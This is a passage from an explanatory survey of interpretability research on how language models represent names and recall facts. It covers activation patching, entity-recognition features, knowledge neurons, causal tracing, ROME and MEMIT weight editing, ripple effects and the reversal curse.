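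Some similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864, on a different measure) than trained ones (0.612). Networks of similar design process text in similar ways even with random weights, so a similarity score means little without an untrained network for comparison.

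A stricter test is to match two models by structure alone, with no paired vectors to learn from. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates between models that turn whole texts into vectors. It maps both sets of vectors into a shared space and is trained partly so that translating a vector there and back returns the original. For one pair of models, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector 95% of the time. An older method that also works without pairs never found the right text, yet its vectors were nearly as similar to the correct ones on average (0.85, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec), so high average similarity doesn't show that individual matches are correct.

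Unlike the compass, these spaces evidently have few symmetries that could cause one text to be mistaken for another. But both models were trained on text, so the result connects texts only with other texts. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match images to words without paired examples have worked in restricted settings, such as a set of 100 categories, but do not scale to realistic data.

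### Whether the model uses the map

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's output, as the taxi experiment suggested. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled their probes, and found some whose activity varied with the location or date of the things named. They then fixed the value of one such neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this value changed the decade the model predicted.

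They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the words that became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, most of these were codes for types of climate, which depend on where a place is. For another, several were "Europe", as in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. These lists contain only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, so they show that the model uses the neurons in some contexts but not how much it depends on them overall.

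*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies a similar test across models. For each word, the researchers calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They found that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligned these directions between language and vision models. They then took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that processes both images and text. The second model reported the corresponding object only in that region.

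This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the direction from the text model had the predicted effect in a system processing a picture. But developers often build such systems by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, so part of the match may come from what both models learned from text. Fitting the rotation also required words whose counterparts were already known, just as GPT-3 had to be given the direction of north.

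## How a model gets from a name to a fact

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital must come from the model's weights.

Researchers have worked out parts of how a model gets from a name to a fact. Roughly, the model combines the pieces of the name, detects whether the name is familiar, adds facts about whatever the name stands for, and moves the relevant fact to the position where it predicts the next token. No experiment has followed one prompt through all these steps. The evidence comes from different models, including Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-2 and Claude, which may not all work the same way.

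### Activation patching

Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose they want to know where a model carries the information about the state in these two prompts:

- "The capital of Texas is"
- "The capital of California is"

They would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Texas prompt and save its activations.
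2. Run it on the California prompt, but at one layer and one token position, replace the residual stream with the saved version.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether its answer has moved from "Sacramento" towards "Austin".
4. Repeat this for every layer and position.

Before the first layer, a patch at the state's name changes the answer completely, because nothing else differs between the prompts. A patch at "is" does nothing there, because no information about the state has reached that position yet. After the last layer, only a patch at "is" has any effect. Patching the layers in between shows at which layers the information moves from the name to "is".

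The usual measure is the proportion of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − California) / (Texas − California)

Each term is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". If this difference is −4 on the California prompt, 4 on the Texas prompt and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%. A high recovery shows that the information passes through the patched location, but the weights that supplied it may be elsewhere.

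### From word pieces to a word

A common name like Dallas may be a single token, but many words are split into several. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Since each position in such models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the last piece is the first position where the whole word is available.

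Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the model assembles a word at the word's last piece. They took the activation vector from that position and put it in place of the X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". Given vectors from layers 5 to 7 of its 32 layers, Llama 2 wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. But for 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no single representation of each of these words, or it may have one that this method cannot read.

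Researchers also split words that are normally one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the last piece's vector was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other word's in over 80% of cases. For misspelled words, the figure was about 40%.

Feucht and colleagues found a side effect of this process when they trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy typically fell sharply in the early layers, as if a representation of the films had replaced the information about the separate words. Most other tokens did not show this drop. However, the drop is a poor way to detect words and names, because when the researchers used it to search for the model's own vocabulary, they found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words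 in their texts.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching and found that Llama 2 assembles English words from their pieces in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, sometimes through the pieces in between, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues could best read out whole words in later layers, so a word may be assembled several layers before it is in a form that their method can read.

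### Known and unknown names

A model can put together the parts of a name it has no facts about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a difference in how Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, represents familiar and unfamiliar names. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each represents from the texts that activate it.

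The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on unknown names, such as "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

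These features affect whether the chat version of Gemma 2 answers a question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, as well as one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so these tests do not show that the features matter as much in normal use. But preventing the model from using the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that it normally relies on this direction.

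Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and "known" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, Claude declined to answer.

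### From a name to its attributes

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied what happens after the model has assembled a name. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

The model predicts the answer at "by", the final position, so information about the company has to get there through attention. To find out when this happens, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the name in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore seems to receive information about what the prompt is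 asking before information about the company.

Meanwhile, the vector at the name's last token accumulates associations. At each layer, Geva and colleagues listed the 50 tokens the model would rank highest if it predicted the next token directly from this vector. For "Iron Man", the list in a late layer included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half the tokens on such lists also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, even with common words excluded. Cancelling the output of early feed-forward layers at the name's last token cut this proportion by about 88%, while cancelling the output of attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The feed-forward layers therefore supply most of the associations, which fits the view that they store facts.

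Attention then usually selects the association that answers the question. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the final position favoured the correct answer over every other token. Feed-forward layers did this in 31.3% of prompts. When attention did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the name's vector favoured, so the attention layer was doing more than copying the strongest association. In about 30% of these cases, the weights of a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, linked the name to the answer, so some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention layers.

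These measurements rely on translating vectors into vocabulary tokens, which is only approximate, especially in early layers. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), factual associations in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, are concentrated more in attention than in feed-forward layers. But Ferrando and colleagues found a sequence similar to GPT-2's in Gemma 2. They also found that the "unknown" feature weakens the attention that would normally extract facts from the name, which links recognising a name to recalling facts about it.

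### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt about Dallas requires two facts, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for Claude's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than individual neurons. They then calculated which features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together with the Texas features, these made "Austin" the most likely answer.

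The substitute only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the account by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the answer must have depended on the intermediate features for the state.

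The Dallas features in Claude also increase the probability of "Austin" directly. This could be a simple association, since the two cities often appear in the same texts. Claude uses both routes at once, so a correct answer to a question like this does not show that it worked out the intermediate step.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests intermediate steps on more prompts and newer models. It uses the same kind of directions as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, one for each token the model could produce. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

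They tried 50 prompts of this kind, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the intermediate worked earlier in the network than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If replacing "spider" had worked only because its direction contained some of the direction for "8", both replacements should have worked at the same depth.

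The same replacement can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The successes are evidence for something like the shared entry in the description-length calculation, in which a model attaches many facts to one representation of a person.

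However, the model does not use this representation for everything that depends on the same fact. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the passage's language in another form, which it uses to write.

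### Who has what in a story

A model can get the capital of Texas from its weights, but not the contents of a jar in a new story. If the jar holds a key and a tin holds stamps, the model has to use its activations to link each container to its contents, which researchers call binding.

*Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) describes evidence from Feng and Steinhardt and others that models use identifiers to link a name to a fact in the text. After the text "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", the activations at "Alice" and "Paris" share one identifying vector, and those at "Bob" and "Tokyo" share another. These vectors represent neither a word nor a position in the text. If researchers swap them, the model answers that Alice is in Tokyo.

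An identifier can link a person to a city while carrying no information about either. To answer a question about Alice, attention could find the city with the same identifier and copy its name, without any representation of Alice being in Paris. This would be enough for a model to answer questions about people who exist only in one text, like Anna in Calais.

Finding the right fact is harder when the model must also track what people believe. Suppose the key is in the jar when Maya leaves the room, and her brother then moves it to the tin. The model must link the key to the tin to say where it is, and to the jar to predict where Maya will look, so a single link is not enough. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that models track beliefs by looking back to earlier information.

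### Two descriptions of one thing

If models separate sense from referent, as Frege did, two descriptions of the same thing should produce different states that have something in common. Paperno argues that words, concepts and properties of referents can all be recovered from the residual stream. The main example is a study by Song, Paperno and Gatt of models that process both images and text.

The models had to say whether one object, such as a red circle, was to the left or right of another, such as a blue square. The researchers changed either the scene, by swapping the two objects' positions, or the question, by asking instead where the square was relative to the circle. In both cases, the correct answer changed.

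They found a set of vectors that represents where an object is and a direction that represents its role in the question, either as the object to locate or as the point of comparison. Changing the position vectors at the objects' names, without changing the image or text, reversed the models' answers up to 75% to 94% of the time. Changing the role direction made the correct answer less likely. Paperno interprets position as a property of the referent and role as part of the sense.

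The experiment shows that a model can represent what is in a scene separately from how a question is organised. This is not quite Frege's distinction, because both questions call the circle "the red circle", while Frege's examples use two different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the red circle" and "the shape next to the square". Paperno also leaves open whether models determine a referent before its description, or both together.

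In a study of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. They never named the condition, but the description activated features that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested checking for a loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. So the description of the symptoms activated some of the same features as the name, and these features affected the answer.

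*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this more broadly. For each intermediate, such as China, the researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that pointed to it with different clues and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average for all the intermediates, leaving a vector for what the clues had in common. Only about 10% to 15% of the variation in this vector lay along directions for producing particular words. But swapping that part for the same part of another intermediate's vector changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so on 28%.

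Different descriptions can therefore lead to a common state that the model uses, as an internal mapping requires. It is less clear whether this state stands for the thing or for its usual name, since its most effective part consists of directions for producing words. These experiments also don't test the case that interested Frege most, in which someone understands two descriptions but does not know that they fit the same thing. One could test this with a person whom a model has learned about under two names in separate texts. If facts learned under one name were unavailable under the other, the model would have two representations of the same person.

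### One concept in several languages

A name and its translation are also two expressions with one referent. The best-known example of a model linking such expressions is an earlier Claude model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Paperno, the feature is active on descriptions of the bridge in English and other languages, and on pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

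Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. Claude answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

Paragraphs and their translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

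The shared features still favour English, because they often have stronger direct connections to English words. In the 2026 study, the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active while a model computed the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English words may appear because the shared representation is partly an English word, or because the method can only describe a concept through single tokens and English has more single tokens for the concepts involved.

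### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their examples come from these successful cases, so the Dallas prompt may be unusually easy to explain.

Part of the gap exists because the features do not fully reproduce Claude's activations. The researchers add correction terms for the difference but cannot interpret them. They also take Claude's attention patterns as given, so their method can trace what passes from "Dallas" to the final position, but not why Claude attended to "Dallas". In the prompts about opposites, an important step worked by changing which positions Claude attended to, and the method could not detect it.

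In the 2026 study, the directions for words account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly unreadable. They could still explain more than 10% of what the model does, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the answer. But suppressing them left much of the model's behaviour intact, including fluent writing and simple recall. The method is therefore better at finding the intermediate step in a question about Texas than at explaining how the model recalls a single fact about Dallas.

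## Where in the weights facts are stored

To complete "Calais is in" with "France", a model has to get the country from its weights. Most of the associations a model builds up while processing a name come from its feed-forward layers, so researchers have mostly looked for individual facts there. Some have traced a fact to a handful of neurons and others to a range of middle layers, and they have tested these claims by trying to edit the stored facts.

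### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted a feed-forward layer as a list of memories, each with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for a stream vector x is

FF(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key determines how strongly the memory responds to x, and the value is what the memory adds to the stream. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.

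Suppose the stream has only four entries and contains (3, 1, 0, 0) at the name "Calais". The third entry makes "France" more likely as an answer, and the fourth "England". An invented layer with three memories would work like this:

| Key | Match with x | Negative matches set to zero | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 0) |
| (−1, 2, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
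| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The layer adds (0, 0, 6.5, 0.5) to the stream, so "France" gets a much higher score than "England".

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends the key-value interpretation to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, with the training examples as the keys. The interpretation is therefore partly just algebra, and we need experiments to find out what a trained model stores in these memories.

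Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often just ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows, or a kind of phrase, such as a range of times.

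None of these examples is a fact about a particular thing. A single memory also seldom determines the output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual memory.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a few neurons express a given fact. A neuron here is one key-value pair, and its activation is how strongly the key matches. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

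For each neuron, the researchers raised the activation from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons with high scores, then narrowed these to the ones shared by many differently worded prompts for the same fact, which should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained. The number is small partly because they adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five.

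Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the neurons with the highest activations changed the probability by less than 2%. Two facts about the same relation, such as two countries' capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. So some of the neurons for Dublin may be about capitals in general.

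Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adding a multiple of the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's first choice in only 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. The neurons clearly affect the answer, but suppressing them leaves most of its probability in place.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to search for facts in GPT-2 XL. The method runs one prompt three times, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

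1. In the clean run, the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the saved activation at one layer and one token.

The effect of the restored activation is

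effect = P("Seattle" with noise and restoration) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

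Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a name's referent, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact. Because causal tracing measures activations and the claim is about weights, they tested it by trying to write new facts into a single layer.

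### Rewriting one fact

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second set of weights in a feed-forward layer as a table W that turns a key k into a value Wk. In this version, k is the whole pattern of neuron activations instead of a single neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Run the model on the name after about 50 random openings, and average the patterns at the name's last token. This gives the key k\*.
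2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that k\* now leads to v\*:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times u · k, so u should match k\* and as few common activation patterns as possible. C records which patterns are common in ordinary text.

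For example, suppose someone wants to edit a fact about Calais, whose key is (1, 0), without affecting Dunkirk, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). If u is (1, 0), Calais gets the full change, but Dunkirk gets 60% of it. If u is (1, −0.75), Calais still gets the full change, and Dunkirk gets 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last gives the percentage in which the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

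| | Original prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME's edits also affected what the model wrote when it wasn't prompted for the edited fact. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model completed the prompt "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" by crediting him with the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy both before and after the edit. The edit to Curie therefore affected more than one wording, as one would expect if the layer adds properties to a representation of him.

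### Ten thousand facts at once

ROME's results get worse after a few dozen edits to the same model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts together. Instead of forcing each new key to lead to exactly the right value, it chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error

Σ_old |Wk − m|² + Σ_new |Wk − m|²

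where m is the value that each key should lead to. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so the method estimates their combined effect from a sample of text.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The first layer makes about a sixth of the necessary change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last makes the rest.

After 10,000 false facts from CounterFact were edited into GPT-J's weights, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time when the prompts were rephrased. For similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. When the edits were made with ROME instead, all three post-edit figures were about 50%.

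Adding facts one after another is harder than adding them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers used MEMIT to edit GPT-J many times in sequence, the model's recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened and it lost some earlier edits. With ROME, it lost almost three times as many. So new facts share weights with one another and with the facts already stored, unlike entries in a database.

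### Editing where tracing finds nothing

If editing works because it changes the weights that store a fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. The facts varied a lot around the average pattern, and tracing placed many of them in layers that MEMIT does not edit, such as layers 16 to 20.

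They used ROME to edit each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. In layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also measured the effects on rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts, used other editing methods, and tried erasing and strengthening facts, for which the original location should matter more. In all of these tests, tracing still explained at most about three percentage points more of the variation.

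Their explanation is that each layer adds to the stream, so a large enough addition in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the layer can change the answer, but not that training stored the fact there. This weakens the main argument from ROME, but not its tracing results, which concern where the model carries information about the subject.

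### Grammar neurons and tooth pain

Other researchers accept that these methods find something in the feed-forward layers but doubt that it is knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the method for finding knowledge neurons to look for grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By their measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts and occurred in the same upper layers.

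Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together more than the grammatical rule. Suppression rarely changed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect word. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

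Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two harder tests, on symmetry and synonyms. In the symmetry test, they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada's federal system and Rome as the capital of Italy. In the synonym test, they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. ROME did much worse on both tests than on the original prompts, in GPT-2 XL and in Llama 2. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

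The grammar results are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the same kind of memory could hold both grammar and facts. The synonym results are stronger evidence. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" had produced the same state at the edited layer, the edit would have changed both answers. The edited association was therefore tied to one expression rather than to the condition it refers to. But ROME deliberately limits its effect on other keys, so the failure may reflect ROME's design more than how a model stores facts it learns from many texts in many wordings.

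### Facts that follow from an edit

Changing one fact usually changes others. If Lionel Messi moves from a French football club to an American one, he probably also lives in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects. They built a test of about 5,000 edits, with six kinds of questions. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

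| What the question tests | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's siblings | should include Prince |
| Facts about the new answer | Professions of Prince's siblings | should include Nicholas's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | should include Nicholas |
| Other names for the subject | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | should include Nicholas |
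| Other correct answers | Whether Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | should stay the same |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother | should stay the same |

Three editing methods, tested on five models, did poorly on most of these. Larger models handled the consequences better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best but still left many errors.

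The comparison suggests that the models could often work out a fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but not when an edit had put it in a feed-forward layer. One possible reason is that ROME changes what the model adds at the last token of "Prince". A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, so the model might recall the founder in a layer after the edited one.

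An edit may also spread according to how a model arranges its representations rather than what follows logically from the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that most unwanted changes come from correlations between those representations. Researchers are still trying to control both kinds of effect, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

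An edit is also an unusual way to learn a fact. A person given one false memory, with every related memory unchanged, would probably be inconsistent too. Failed ripple effects are therefore good evidence that changing one association doesn't update everything a model has stored about the subject, but weaker evidence about how the model organised those facts before the edit.

### One-way associations

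Ordinary training can also produce facts that a model can recall in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others named this the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete the statement when given the name, but couldn't identify the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". If the statement was in the prompt, models could answer in both directions.

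Berglund and others found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Many more texts presumably introduce Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother than introduce Tom Cruise as her son, so GPT-4 was probably trained much more on naming the parent from the celebrity.

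Edits have the same limitation. According to Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both requires two edits. This is because, in the key-value formula, the key is a pattern at the first name and the value makes the second name more likely, so the second name does not activate that memory.

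The reversal curse doesn't rule out a shared entry for each person or place. A printed telephone directory lists all of a subscriber's details under one name, but a reader who has only the number must search the whole book. Similarly, a model could have one representation of Tom Cruise that leads to his mother, his films and his birthplace, and another of his mother that doesn't lead back to him. The reversal curse does count against the stronger idea that a model stores the relation between two people once and can use it in either direction.

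GPT-4's scores are also only a rough guide to newer models. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can list possible children and check each one using the child-to-parent association it has stored. A correct answer reached this way wouldn't show that the model had also stored the reverse association.

### Layers, neurons and experts

The safest claim is that these facts are in the weights, because the prompts don't contain the answers and changing a single table of weights is enough to change the answers. But a model may use many other weights to recall the same fact.

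Facts are concentrated in certain layers only on average, and which layers those are depends on how researchers look. Dai and colleagues, who examined the position where BERT fills in the answer, found knowledge neurons mainly in the top layers. Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers, at the subject's name. The two results may not conflict, because a model could recall a fact at the name in the middle layers and turn it into a word at the answer position near the top.

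Causal tracing can't give an exact layer either, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, as Hase and colleagues explain. The pattern also varies between models, and those based on Qwen seem to keep more of their factual associations in attention layers. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), tracing did favour the first of two feed-forward layers in a toy model, consistent with the earlier results.

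The least supported claim is that a fact sits in a few identifiable neurons. Researchers can find neurons that influence an answer and often say what those neurons respond to. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that individual memories are almost as easy to interpret as features extracted with a separate network. But the neurons attributed to a fact depend on the search method. When *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared methods on a model that handles images and text, the neurons chosen by one earlier method did not seem strongly related to any specific knowledge. The evidence fits a fact being spread over many neurons, a few of which matter more than the rest.

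Many current models make location harder still to define, because they are mixtures of experts. In these models, a router sends each token through only a few of a layer's alternative feed-forward networks, called experts:

FF(x) = Σₑ gₑ(x) FFₑ(x)

Here gₑ(x) is the weight that the router gives to expert e, which is zero for most experts. The main localisation experiments used models without experts, such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, so their results may not apply to models with experts. The router's choice depends on the stream vector, which also contains information from earlier in the text. "Calais" might therefore go to one expert in a sentence about ferries and to another in a sentence about lace. The model would then have to store the same fact in both experts or in a part of the network that every token uses. An edit to one expert would have no effect when the router chose the other.

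## How much the weights hold, and what happens when facts are moved outside them

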